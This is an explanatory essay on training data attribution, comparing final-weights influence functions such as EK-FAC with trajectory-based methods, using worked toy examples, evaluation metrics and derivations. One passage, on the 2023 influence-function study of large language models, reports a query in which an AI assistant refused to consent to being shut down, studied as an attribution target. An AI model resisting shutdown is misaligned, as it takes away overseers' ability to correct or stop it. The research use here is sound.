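# Whether influence functions on final weights can replace attribution along the training run

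## What attribution asks and what each kind of method needs

Training data attribution estimates how a machine-learning model's behavior depends on particular examples in its training data. When a language model states a false date or writes insecure code, for example, attribution estimates which training documents made that output more or less likely, and by how much. Statisticians worked on a smaller version of this problem long before large neural networks existed. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace it to early work on linear regression, where a single outlier can move the fitted line almost anywhere.

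Most attribution methods that require little enough compute for large models use gradients (explained below), but they differ in what else they need. A final-weights method uses only the finished model and its training corpus. EK-FAC influence functions, which approximate the curvature of the training loss around the finished weights, are one example. A trajectory method also uses information from during training, such as saved copies of the model, the order of the data, and the optimizer's settings and internal state. Weights and a corpus are much easier to share than a record of the whole run, so it matters whether a final-weights method can replace a trajectory method, and for which purposes.

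### Training in miniature

A simple example is a model that predicts how many days a parcel will take to arrive. It has one *weight*, an adjustable number w, and predicts w days for every parcel. The training data are four parcels, which took 4, 8, 6 and 2 days. The *loss* measures how wrong a prediction is. For a parcel that took y days, the loss here is half the squared error, ½(w − y)². The *gradient* is the slope of the loss as w changes, which is w − y. Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving w against the gradient, and the *learning rate*, here 0.25, sets how far. Each step uses the summed gradients of a *batch*, a small group of examples.

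Suppose w starts at 0 and the first batch holds the 4-day and 8-day parcels. Their gradients are −4 and −8, which sum to −12, and subtracting a quarter of that sum from w raises it to 3. The second batch holds the 6-day and 2-day parcels. At w = 3 their gradients are −3 and +1, which sum to −2, so the same rule moves w to 3.5. A copy of w saved after the first batch would be a *checkpoint*.

Plain gradient descent carries only the weights from one step to the next. Developers of modern models almost always use a more elaborate optimizer, AdamW (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*). For every weight, AdamW also keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and scales each step by them. These averages are the *optimizer state*. Resuming a run properly requires the optimizer state as well as the weights (Inkawhich, 2018,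 *Saving and Loading Models*, a guide for the PyTorch software library), and storing it often makes a checkpoint two or three times the size of the model alone.

Real training runs do the same thing at a larger scale. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 family of language models includes one with 32 billion parameters, or weights. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that its initial training used 5.5 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read) in batches of 8 million, which comes to nearly 700,000 steps.

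### The question, and the price of an exact answer

Before calculating anything, researchers must choose which behavior to explain, which units of data to credit (single tokens, documents or entire datasets) and what counts as influence (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Data Attribution*). The model output or test example being explained is called the *query*. Most methods give each training example a score. The size of the score represents the strength of the effect, and its sign shows whether the example reinforces the behavior or works against it.

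The simplest measure of influence is *leave-one-out*, which retrains the model without the example and measures how the query changes. Suppose the query is the loss on a new parcel that took 6 days. At w = 3.5 that loss is 3.125. If we repeat the two steps without the 8-day parcel, w ends at 2.5, where the loss is 6.125. The 8-day parcel therefore scores +3, the rise in loss when it is absent. Without the 2-day parcel, w ends at 3.75 and the loss falls to about 2.53, so that parcel scores about −0.59, which means that including it in training made the query loss higher.

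If we swap the two batches, the full run ends at w = 4, where the query loss is 2, and the run without the 2-day parcel still ends at 3.75. The 2-day parcel now scores about +0.53. The sign has flipped, even though the data and the learning rate are the same, because a 2-day parcel moves the prediction up at w = 0 and down at w = 3. This is the basic reason to suspect that the path matters. However, training for only two steps inflates the effect. If training had continued in smaller and smaller steps until w settled at 5, the average of the four parcels, the order of the batches would have stopped mattering. How close a real language model comes to settling is an empirical question.

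Leave-one-out takes five training runs for four parcels. For n examples it takes n + 1, which Hammoudeh and Lowd judge impractical even for the biggest companies. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, including its later stages, took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, assuming a chip rents for $2 an hour. One more such run for each of the 3.87 billion documents in the main training mix would cost about ten quadrillion dollars.

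Chance is an obstacle as well as money. The initial weights and the order of the data are random, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different models, and the effect of one document among billions can be too small to detect against that variation. Averaging over repeated runs helps, but halving the error takes four times as many runs. Chance also makes "train again" ambiguous. It could mean replaying the same batches with one parcel missing, as in the parcel example, or reshuffling the data and training a fresh model. In *Position*, a paper calling for a science of training dynamics, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note that these procedures answer different questions and that published work commonly confuses them.

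Any attribution method that runs at scale produces estimates that are hard to check. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) still describe direct verification on large models as computationally prohibitive, and say that its absence has left the field without reliable evaluation.

### What the investigator has to work with

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, distinguish three levels of access.

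| Level of access | What the investigator has besides the training data | What that permits | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm available | The means to run training again | Retraining on altered data | The developer |
| Checkpoints available | Weights or gradients from during the run, plus details such as learning rates | Tracing an example's effect through the run | The developer, in most cases |
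| Final model only | The finished weights | Calculations at, or further training from, the finished weights | Anyone who can download the model |

A developer can land in the bottom row too, if rerunning the algorithm costs too much.

Wei and colleagues think the level of access changes the question. Someone who can retrain the model is studying the training algorithm, while someone with checkpoints is studying one trajectory. With only the final model, they argue, there is no clear way to "go back in time" and find out what an example contributed. It is still possible to measure how sensitive the finished model is to that example. Reading a final-weights score as history therefore assumes that present sensitivity tracks past contribution, which may well be true in many cases.

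All three levels require the training data. Wei and colleagues motivate the final-model-only setting with the models that anyone can download from Hugging Face, a hosting site. But many models with public weights are released without their training corpus, and an investigator who has only the weights has no training examples to score. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied cases where the developer hides the model partly or completely. They still assumed access to the full dataset, reasoning that losing the data harms attribution more than losing the model does.

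The asymmetry arises because an investigator who has the data can train a stand-in for a hidden model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, this worked fairly well when the stand-in came from the same architecture family as the hidden model and failed otherwise. They find the European Union's AI Act somewhat encouraging because it requires providers of general-purpose models to publish detailed summaries of their training data, but a document's gradient can't be computed from such a summary.

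Some releases give much fuller access. The first model in the Olmo series, described in *OLMo* (2024), came with more than 500 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps, and with tools for reproducing the data order. The Olmo 3 release also includes the checkpoints and data from every stage. These releases let outsiders try both families of method on the same model.

### Four meanings of "substitute"

Whether one method can replace another depends on how the scores will be used. Someone dividing royalties among data providers needs both methods to give the same scores, at least up to a common scale, because a document with twice the score would earn twice the money. Wei and colleagues test for this with cosine similarity, which is high when two sets of scores agree in sign and relative size.

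Often only the ranking matters. Someone cleaning a dataset wants the most harmful documents at the top of a list and does not care whether the top score is 0.9 or 900. The common measure here is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Here are some made-up scores for five documents, with ranks in parentheses:

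| Document | Actual effect on retraining | Final-weights estimate | Trajectory estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 (1) | 0.5 (3) | 40 (1) |
| B | 7 (2) | 0.9 (1) | 31 (2) |
| C | 4 (3) | 0.6 (2) | −6 (5) |
| D | 2 (4) | 0.3 (4) | 22 (3) |
| E | −1 (5) | 0.1 (5) | 3 (4) |

If there are no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a document's two ranks and n is the number of documents. Between retraining and the final-weights estimate, the differences are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so their squares sum to 6 and the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Between retraining and the trajectory estimate, the differences are 0, 0, 2, 1 and 1, which also gives 0.7.

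The two methods are therefore equally accurate when measured against retraining. But they make different mistakes: the squared differences between their estimates sum to 16, and the correlation is only 0.2. An investigator who switched from one to the other would get a quite different list, headed by B instead of A. Rank correlation also weights a swap at the bottom of the list as heavily as one at the top, which is a drawback when the corpus has billions of documents and a person will read a few dozen.

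An outside auditor may only want both methods to support the same conclusion about where a behavior came from. Two lists with no documents in common can still do this if both consist of posts from one forum. To test whether methods find the true source, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so that only known documents could have taught it the answers, and counted how many of those documents each method placed at the top. Details unrelated to the choice between final weights and trajectory strongly affected the results. In one case, changing the loss used to compute the gradients moved a true source document from 582nd place out of 1,000 to first. A gap between two methods in an experiment may come from a detail like this.

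A ranking of documents also needs interpretation before it can support a conclusion. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers used EK-FAC to trace toxic output in a small language model. Dropping the top-scoring 10% of documents cut toxicity by no more than 10%. The document scores had combined the effects of shared common words like "the" and "of", odd tokens in harmless text, and toxic passages. Once the researchers separated these and suppressed the relevant tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten.

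### Who would need the training run

Biderman and colleagues want researchers to ask why a model developed a behavior, and they regard the finished model as one snapshot of a longer process. Part of their evidence is that intermediate checkpoints are better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what a model will end up memorizing. This suggests that the run holds useful information, though it does not show that attribution needs it. Matlin and colleagues ask more narrowly which decisions a trajectory estimate can settle that an endpoint estimate cannot.

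For a developer, whether final-weights methods are good enough is mostly a matter of cost and engineering. For a regulator, an academic or a publisher whose articles went into the corpus, it determines what to ask for. If these methods are good enough for the purpose, outsiders need only the weights and the corpus, which the developer can supply long after training ends. If they are not, outsiders need checkpoints, data order and perhaps optimizer state, and a developer who did not save those during training cannot produce them later without training the model again.

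## Choosing the counterfactual and measuring accuracy against it

Before asking a developer for checkpoints, an investigator has to decide what "the effect of a document" means. Every attribution score compares the actual model with a counterfactual one, which the investigator can specify in several ways. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, argues that disagreements between attribution papers usually come from this choice and not from the quality of the estimates.

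The parcel model shows how much the choice of counterfactual can matter. In the original run, w started at 0, reached 3 after the 4-day and 8-day parcels, and ended at 3.5 after the 6-day and 2-day parcels. Here are four ways to define the effect of the 2-day parcel.

| Target | What it compares | Change in w without the 2-day parcel | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average retraining | Fresh runs with and without the parcel, averaged over random choices such as batch order | 0 | A developer planning the next model |
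| Run-specific leave-one-out | This run and an exact replay without the parcel | +0.25 | Someone investigating one particular model |
| Proximal Bregman response | The finished weights and nearby weights that fit the parcel worse but otherwise keep the model's predictions | +0.5 | Someone checking the approximations in a final-weights method |
| Further training | Two continuations from the finished weights, with and without the parcel | +0.375 after one step on the whole dataset, approaching +1 | Someone with only the finished model and the corpus |

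The first row is zero because the parcel's effect is +0.25 with the batches in their original order and −0.25 with them swapped. All four rows are correct, and an estimator that matches one of them exactly will not match the others.

### The average over new runs

The average-retraining target compares the mean outcome with and without a training example over many random seeds, which set the initial weights and data order. It suits a developer deciding whether to drop a website from the next corpus, since the next run's initial weights and data order are not yet known.

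Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected squared error of any prediction about a retrained model into two parts:

expected error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of outcomes between runs

A better attribution method can shrink the first part. No method can shrink the second, because that variation does not come from the data.

Averaging predictions over training runs can also hide a training point's effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes a small regression task in which removing one training point shifted the average prediction most. Removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. A developer who wants repeatable results would need to know about both points. Attribution scores also vary between runs. *f-INE* (2025) reports that reshuffling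 the training data changed which examples influence functions and two other common methods selected.

### The run that happened

A regulator asking why a released model gave dangerous advice is interested in that model, not in the average of models that nobody trained. The matching target is run-specific leave-one-out, which Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, take from earlier work by Hara and colleagues. For an example used at step t, it is

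loss on the query after the replay without the example − loss on the query after the original run

The replay keeps the same initial weights, learning rates and batches, except that the example is missing from step t.

Under this definition, an example's score depends on when it is used in training. Suppose we replace the 6-day parcel in the second batch with another 8-day parcel, so that each batch contains one. The run now ends at w = 4, where the loss on a new 6-day parcel is 2. Without the first copy it ends at w = 3, where the loss is 4.5. Without the second copy it ends at w = 2.75, where the loss is about 5.28. The two copies score +2.5 and about +3.28. The first copy had the larger gradient, but the update on the second batch undid half of its effect on w.

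An influence function gives both copies the same score because it uses only their gradients at the final weights. Wang and colleagues treat this as a defect, which it is for questions about a specific run. But equal scores are correct when the counterfactual is an average over retraining runs with random shuffling, because each copy is equally likely to come early or late. This no longer holds if the developer deliberately saves certain data for the end of training, as language model developers often do.

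Ilyas and Engstrom point out that predicting the outcome of a specific run is harder than predicting the average over seeds. Perfect predictions of individual runs could be averaged over many seeds, but even a perfect prediction of the average would not show what happened in one run. However, *MathaMAGICal* (2026) notes that a run-specific score describes only the run and the range of training steps used to calculate it.

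Exact replay is a less natural choice when a model generates some of its own training data, as in reinforcement learning, where it learns from rewards for its own outputs. Removing an early example would change the model's later outputs and so the data it trains on. Rege distinguishes the effect of removing an example when the recorded data is replayed from the effect when the altered model collects new data. The two effects are the same for a fixed corpus, but he constructs a case where they have opposite signs and proves that even complete knowledge of the replays cannot, in general, determine the second effect.

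### The response near the finished weights

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, started from the formula that practitioners use and worked out which quantity it approximates. They named that quantity the *proximal Bregman response function*, or PBRF. It is the set of weights θ that minimizes

average of D(θ, θₛ) over the training data − (1/N) × loss on the removed example + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θₛ‖²

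Here θₛ is the finished weights and N is the number of training examples. D, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those at θₛ. With squared error, D is half the squared difference between the new and old predictions. The middle term rewards the model for getting the removed example wrong. The last term, the damping, penalizes moving the weights far.

In the parcel model without damping, this means minimizing ½(w − 3.5)² − ¼ × ½(w − 2)², which gives w = 4. This objective uses the model's own predictions in place of the true delivery times of the other three parcels.

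Bae and colleagues then broke the gap between retraining and an influence estimate into five parts:

1. **Warm-start gap.** Retraining begins from the initial weights, while an influence function looks for a change near the finished ones. A network with many equally good solutions may reach a different one when it starts over.
2. **Proximity gap.** Damping holds the weights near θₛ, and ordinary training does not.
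3. **Non-convergence gap.** If training stopped early, more training changes the model whether or not anyone removes an example. Continuing without the 2-day parcel takes w from 3.5 to 6, but 1.5 of that increase would have happened anyway.
4. **Linearization error.** An influence function extrapolates along a straight line. For the 2-day parcel it gives +0.375, where the PBRF gives +0.5.
5. **Solver error.** Practical methods only approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient.

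They regard the first three parts as differences between questions and only the last two as errors. To measure all five, they deleted 20 randomly chosen examples, one at a time, from the training data of models for regression, image and language tasks. The first three parts accounted for most of the gap. In a two-layer transformer language model, non-convergence contributed the most, which matters here because developers of large language models also stop training well before convergence.

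On a tenth of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they compared influence estimates with three references. The rank correlations were as follows:

| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Retraining from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
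| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest that results like those in the first column could also arise because a single retraining mostly measures noise, so even a perfect predictor of the average result would correlate poorly with it. Both explanations could be true. Separating them would take many retrainings for each deleted example, and Bae and colleagues ran only one for each.

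Later papers use the PBRF itself as a reference. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts it as the quantity that EK-FAC should approximate, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses it in place of retraining to evaluate estimates for groups of examples. The PBRF is good for checking whether a shortcut in the calculation has made the estimates less accurate. But its objective was chosen to be close to influence functions, as Wei and colleagues observe, so a high correlation with it is weak evidence about what retraining would do.

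### Further training, and whether contribution must become sensitivity

Wei and colleagues wanted a target that uses the ordinary training loss and needs nothing beyond the finished model and its data. They continue training from the finished weights twice, once on all the data and once without the example, and take the difference:

score = average over data orders of (output after continuing without the example − output after continuing with everything)

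The subtraction removes the effect of simply training for longer, and the average removes the effect of any one data order.

They tested eight gradient-based methods against this target on four tabular datasets, an image classifier and a BERT language model fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of film reviews. For each dataset, they left out each of 50 or 100 examples in turn and repeated the further training with 100 data orders. They subtracted the average result across the left-out examples, rather than the result of a separate run on all the data, because this gave less noisy comparisons. The study took roughly 3,000 GPU-hours, which is why the models were small.

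First-order methods, which multiply the query's gradient by the training example's gradient and ignore curvature, agreed well with further training at the start, but the agreement decayed as training went on. The parcel model shows why. After one step on all four parcels, the difference in w is exactly the learning rate times the 2-day parcel's gradient, 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, so the gradient alone is enough to compute it. After that, the two continuations have different weights and therefore different gradients, and the difference in w grows toward 1.

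Influence functions were steadier and sometimes improved with more training, but within the amount of training that Wei and colleagues ran, they never matched the first-order methods at their peak. All the methods did much worse on the image and text models than on the tabular ones. In the film-review model, leaving out an example had an effect near zero for all but one or two examples, so there was little for any method to predict.

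The amount of further training is thus part of the target, and Wei and colleagues leave open how much is right. Too little may have no measurable effect, and too much may turn the finished model into a different one. Stopping early will favor first-order methods, while training longer may favor influence functions.

Wei and colleagues argue that final weights can reveal only sensitivity, not past contribution. They are right about the exact history of one run. The two copies of the 8-day parcel made different contributions, but no calculation from the final weights and the parcels could tell the copies apart.

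But the claim is too strong as a general rule. When the loss has a single minimum and training reaches it, as in ordinary linear regression, Wei and colleagues themselves show that further training and retraining give the same answer. Mlodozeniec and colleagues extend part of this to neural networks. They prove that if training settles at a local minimum and some technical conditions hold, an example's effect traced through the run converges to the influence function at the final weights plus a remainder. The remainder lies in directions where the loss is flat and depends on the run's history. When they trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two estimates rose to about 0.9 late in training, and the remainder barely affected the predictions.

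Wei and colleagues used the same concrete dataset and found that gradient-based scores had almost no correlation with leave-one-out retraining from scratch. This does not contradict the result from Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who instead compared influence functions with the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight within the same run. Final weights can therefore support claims about contribution when training has settled and the remainder is small. Each condition is less likely to hold for a language model that sees most of its corpus only once and stops training while its loss is still falling.

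### The linear datamodeling score

Because deleting one document changes so little, evaluators usually delete many. The standard test is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023. For one query it works like this:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, each typically containing half of it.
2. Train models on each subset with several random seeds, and average the query output over the seeds.
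3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the sums and the averaged outputs.

The evaluator then averages the result over many queries. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for attribution, estimates that the evaluation requires hundreds of retraining runs.

Suppose a corpus has four documents. P and Q state the same fact, R adds a second fact that completes the answer to the query, and S is slightly misleading. An attribution method scores them 3, 2, 1 and −1. The output is the probability that the model gives the right answer, and the values here are made up:

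| Subset | Summed score (rank) | Average output after retraining (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q | 5 (1) | 0.50 (3) |
| P, R | 4 (2) | 0.70 (1) |
| Q, R | 3 (3) | 0.60 (2) |
| P, S | 2 (4) | 0.40 (4) |
| Q, S | 1 (5) | 0.30 (5) |
| R, S | 0 (6) | 0.20 (6) |

The squared rank differences sum to 6, so the LDS is 1 − 36/210, or about 0.83. The method wrongly ranks P and Q together at the top, although Q adds little once the model has been trained on P.

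No other set of scores could get the order completely right. R would need a higher score than Q because P with R beats P with Q, but Q would need a higher score than R because Q with S beats R with S. The LDS assumes that a set's effect is roughly the sum of its members' effects, which fails when documents repeat or complete each other. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) finds that models that predict a subset's outcome directly can preserve joint effects that summed scores lose.

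Removing half the data at random can also make the LDS understate how much common content matters. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) argues that when more than half of an image generator's training pictures show an attribute such as eyeglasses, many of those pictures remain after the removal, so the generator still learns to draw glasses. The same would presumably apply to a fact that appears on thousands of web pages.

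When outputs are averaged over seeds, the LDS measures how well a method ranks subsets by their average effect, so its target is average retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom use the same name for a different test, a group version of run-specific leave-one-out. They fix the initial weights and data order, remove between 1% and 20% of the examples, retrain, and correlate the method's predictions with the actual outcomes.

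### How retraining noise lowers the score

Even with the target settled, the LDS depends on how many times the evaluator retrains on each subset. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the relationship:

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + noise ratio / seeds)

The true correlation is the correlation between the predictions and the outputs averaged over unlimited seeds. The noise ratio is the variance of the output across seeds on the same subset, divided by the variance across subsets of the output averaged over seeds. Randomness from the seeds adds variance to the outputs that is unrelated to the predictions, so it shrinks the measured correlation toward zero.

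Vary and colleagues estimated median noise ratios for three common benchmarks. In each row below, the true correlation is 0.50, and the last three columns show what an evaluator would observe.

| Benchmark | Noise ratio | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 images | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| BERT fine-tuned on QNLI questions | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
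| GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2 articles | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

CIFAR-10 is probably the noisiest because its models train from scratch, while every BERT or GPT-2 run starts from the same pretrained weights. Using more subsets does not help with this problem, because the estimate still converges to the wrong value.

The remedy is to train at least twice on each subset, estimate the noise variance from the differences between those runs, and subtract it. In Vary and colleagues' tests, this approach needed two to five times fewer retrainings to reproduce a conventional five-seed score. Strictly, the formula applies to Pearson correlation, which uses values rather than ranks. Vary and colleagues convert the result to Spearman correlation by assuming that predictions and outputs are jointly normal. This assumption did not hold exactly for QNLI and WikiText-2, but the average discrepancy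 across 220 settings was below 0.006.

Having few subsets introduces a smaller bias. Sample rank correlations tend to fall short of the true value, and Vary and colleagues correct for this with a formula from 1948:

corrected correlation = ((M + 1) × Spearman − 3 × Kendall) / (M − 2)

M is the number of subsets. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share in opposite orders. In the four-document example, 13 of the 15 pairs are in the same order, so Kendall's correlation is 11/15, or 0.73. If the six subsets had been random draws from a large corpus, the correction would raise the LDS from 0.83 to 0.90. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with the correction gave a result as accurate as 96 without it.

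Within one benchmark, noise lowers every method's score by a similar factor, so it should seldom change which method scores highest. Comparing scores across benchmarks can be very misleading, because this factor can differ between them. A method that scores 0.39 on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on WikiText-2, each with five seeds, may be equally accurate on both.

A difference in target is harder to deal with, because no formula converts one kind of score into another. On CIFAR-10, a method that perfectly predicts the average outcome of retraining would score only about 0.48 against one fresh run per subset, because 1/√4.43 is 0.475. A method that perfectly predicts replays of a single run would score 1 against those replays. This gap would come entirely from the choice of target, so it would not be a reason to prefer either method, even if both papers called their score the LDS.

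## Computing influence from final weights and the corpus

An influence function uses the slope and curvature of the loss at one set of weights to estimate the effect of removing a training example, without retraining. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s for models with a single best fit. Researchers now apply the same formula to neural networks, where most of the conditions behind it don't hold.

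### The derivation

Suppose training has found the weights θ* that minimize the average loss over N examples. At a minimum, the slopes cancel:

average gradient at θ* = 0

This is the *stationarity condition*. Now add a small extra weight ε to the loss on one example, z. The minimum moves to θ(ε), where the slopes must cancel again:

average gradient at θ(ε) + ε × gradient of z at θ(ε) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

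H × dθ/dε + gradient of z = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ × gradient of z

H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. With one weight, it is a single number, the curvature, which is the rate at which the loss's slope changes. When the curvature is higher, the same push moves the minimum less.

Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N. Multiplying the resulting shift in the weights by the query's gradient gives the estimated change in the query loss:

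influence score = (1/N) × query gradient × H⁻¹ × training gradient

As before, a positive score means that the query loss would be higher without the example.

Suppose training on the four parcels had continued until w settled at 5. The Hessian is 1 and the 2-day parcel's gradient is 3, so the formula predicts that removing this parcel would raise w by ¼ × 3 = 0.75. The other three parcels average 6 days, so the true rise is 1. The formula underestimates the rise because it extrapolates linearly, and removing one parcel in four is a large change. In this model with N parcels, the true change is N/(N − 1) times the estimate, so the difference would be negligible with a billion parcels. For a query parcel that took 6 days, the gradient at w = 5 is −1, so the score is −1 × 0.75 = −0.75.

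The derivation assumes a unique optimum. If many sets of weights fit the data equally well, as they usually do in a large network, the shift in the minimum isn't uniquely defined and H has no inverse. The derivation also assumes convergence, because it starts from an average gradient of zero. At w = 3.5, where the two-step run ended, the average gradient is −1.5, so the derivation doesn't apply, although the formula still returns a number.

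Finally, the objective has to be the same average loss throughout training. Language model developers often change the data mixture late in training and then fine-tune on different data, so the final weights may not minimize any single loss that includes every document.

The formula takes little compute if it is evaluated in the right order. An investigator multiplies the query gradient by H⁻¹ once, then takes the inner product of the result with each document's gradient. Scoring a million documents this way requires a million document gradients but only one multiplication by H⁻¹.

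### Replacing the Hessian

Away from a minimum, the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, which are directions in which the loss curves downward. Suppose a model with one weight predicts w², the right answer is 4, and w is 1. The loss is ½(w² − 4)², and its second derivative is

4w² + 2(w² − 4) = 4 − 6 = −2

Dividing by −2 would reverse the sign of every score. The *Gauss-Newton Hessian*, written G, keeps only the first term, which here is 4, and never has a negative eigenvalue. The first term comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the prediction. The second comes from the curvature of the prediction as a function of the weights, so dropping it amounts to treating the network as linear near its final weights. The second term is multiplied by the model's error, so it is zero when the model fits perfectly.

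For language models with the usual loss, G is also the average of each gradient's outer product with itself, provided the labels come from the model's own predictions. To compute these gradients, the investigator runs text through the model, samples a next token from its predictions at each position, and treats that token as correct. Using the real next tokens gives a different matrix with less useful properties.

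G can still have eigenvalues at or near zero, and dividing by those would let nearly flat directions dominate the result. *Damping* adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue before inversion. Without damping, eigenvalues of 10 and 0.001 multiply the two components of the query gradient by 0.1 and 1,000. With λ = 0.1, the multipliers are about 0.099 and 9.9.

### EK-FAC on one layer

Even G is far too big to store. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights, so its part of G has about 4.5 quadrillion entries. EK-FAC represents that part with about 350 million numbers. It treats each layer separately, which assumes that gradients in different layers are uncorrelated.

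A linear layer multiplies an input vector a by a weight matrix to produce its outputs. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs, the gradient for the weight connecting input j to output i is gᵢ × aⱼ. EK-FAC uses this structure as follows:

1. Run a sample of the corpus through the model and record a and g. Average the products of inputs to get the input covariance A, and the products of output gradients to get the output-gradient covariance S.
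2. Find the eigenvectors of A and S. Each pairing of an input direction with an output direction is one direction in the space of the layer's weights.
3. Estimate the curvature along each pairing. An older method, K-FAC, multiplies the two eigenvalues, which is correct if inputs and output gradients are independent. EK-FAC instead measures the average squared gradient along each pairing.
4. Split the query gradient into components along the pairings, and divide each component by its eigenvalue plus λ.
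5. Take the inner product of the result with each training document's gradient, and add up the scores from all the layers.

A made-up layer has two inputs and two outputs. Four cases are equally common in the corpus sample, and each output gradient is equally likely to be positive or negative.

| Case | Input a | Output gradient g |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2) | ±(1, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 2) | ±(1, −1) |
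| 3 | (1, −1) | ±(1, 1) |
| 4 | (1, −1) | ±(3, −3) |

Averaging gives these two matrices:

A = [2.5, 1.5; 1.5, 2.5] and S = [3, −2; −2, 3]

Both have eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1). The eigenvalues are 4 and 1 for A, and 1 and 5 for S. Suppose the query gradient is 2 for the weight from the first input to the first output, and 0 for the other three weights. It then has a component of 1 along every pairing. With λ = 1:

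| Input direction | Output direction | K-FAC eigenvalue | EK-FAC eigenvalue | Query component after damped division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 20 | 4 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 5 | 9 | 1/10 = 0.1 |

K-FAC gets two eigenvalues wrong because it treats inputs and output gradients as independent, but the large output gradients occur only with the input (1, −1). The EK-FAC values are exact here because each case's gradient lies along a single pairing. In a real layer, gradients along different pairings are correlated, and EK-FAC ignores those correlations.

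Training document X has the gradient from case 4, a component of 6 along the last pairing, and document Y has the gradient from case 3, a component of 2 along the third. A plain inner product with the query gradient gives X a score of 6 and Y a score of 2. Leaving out the common factor of 1/N, EK-FAC gives X a score of 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 and Y a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1. Y now scores higher because the rest of the corpus constrains the weights only weakly along its direction, so removing Y would let them move further. K-FAC would have given both documents a score of 1.

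### The first use on large language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, was the first paper to apply EK-FAC influence functions to large language models. The largest models in earlier work were image models with 300 million parameters. The paper covers four language models, ranging from 810 million to 52 billion parameters, and calculates influence only through their multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the weights.

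EK-FAC made the inverse practical to compute, but the researchers still needed a gradient for every candidate document. Computing gradients for the whole corpus would have taken as much compute as pretraining. One shortcut was to keep only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this misses any influence from texts that share the query's ideas but not its words. The other was to scan at least 10 million unfiltered sequences and reuse each gradient for many queries.

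In one query, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential sequences shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but were barely related to it in meaning. For the largest, the top sequence was a science-fiction passage in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Influence was also spread across many sequences. None of the eight queries whose scores the researchers plotted had a sequence with an influence above 1, the level at which one extra copy would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7.

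These results are the formula's output, and nobody retrained a model of that size to check them. The researchers tested EK-FAC against the proximal Bregman response, the target described in the previous section. It did about as well as LiSSA, a much slower iterative method, and better than plain gradient inner products. They cautioned that this target is local to the trained weights, and expected their estimates to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits or a global reorganization of the network's representations. They also computed the scores on pretrained models, while the refusal came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant. The scores can therefore help explain how a model learned to produce such an answer, but not why the assistant gave it.

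Later software has made the calculation much faster. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran EK-FAC on a 110-billion-parameter model using four H200 chips. They stored a and g instead of full gradients where that was more efficient, and randomly projected each vector down to 64 dimensions. For a model of that size, they measured speed and memory but not accuracy.

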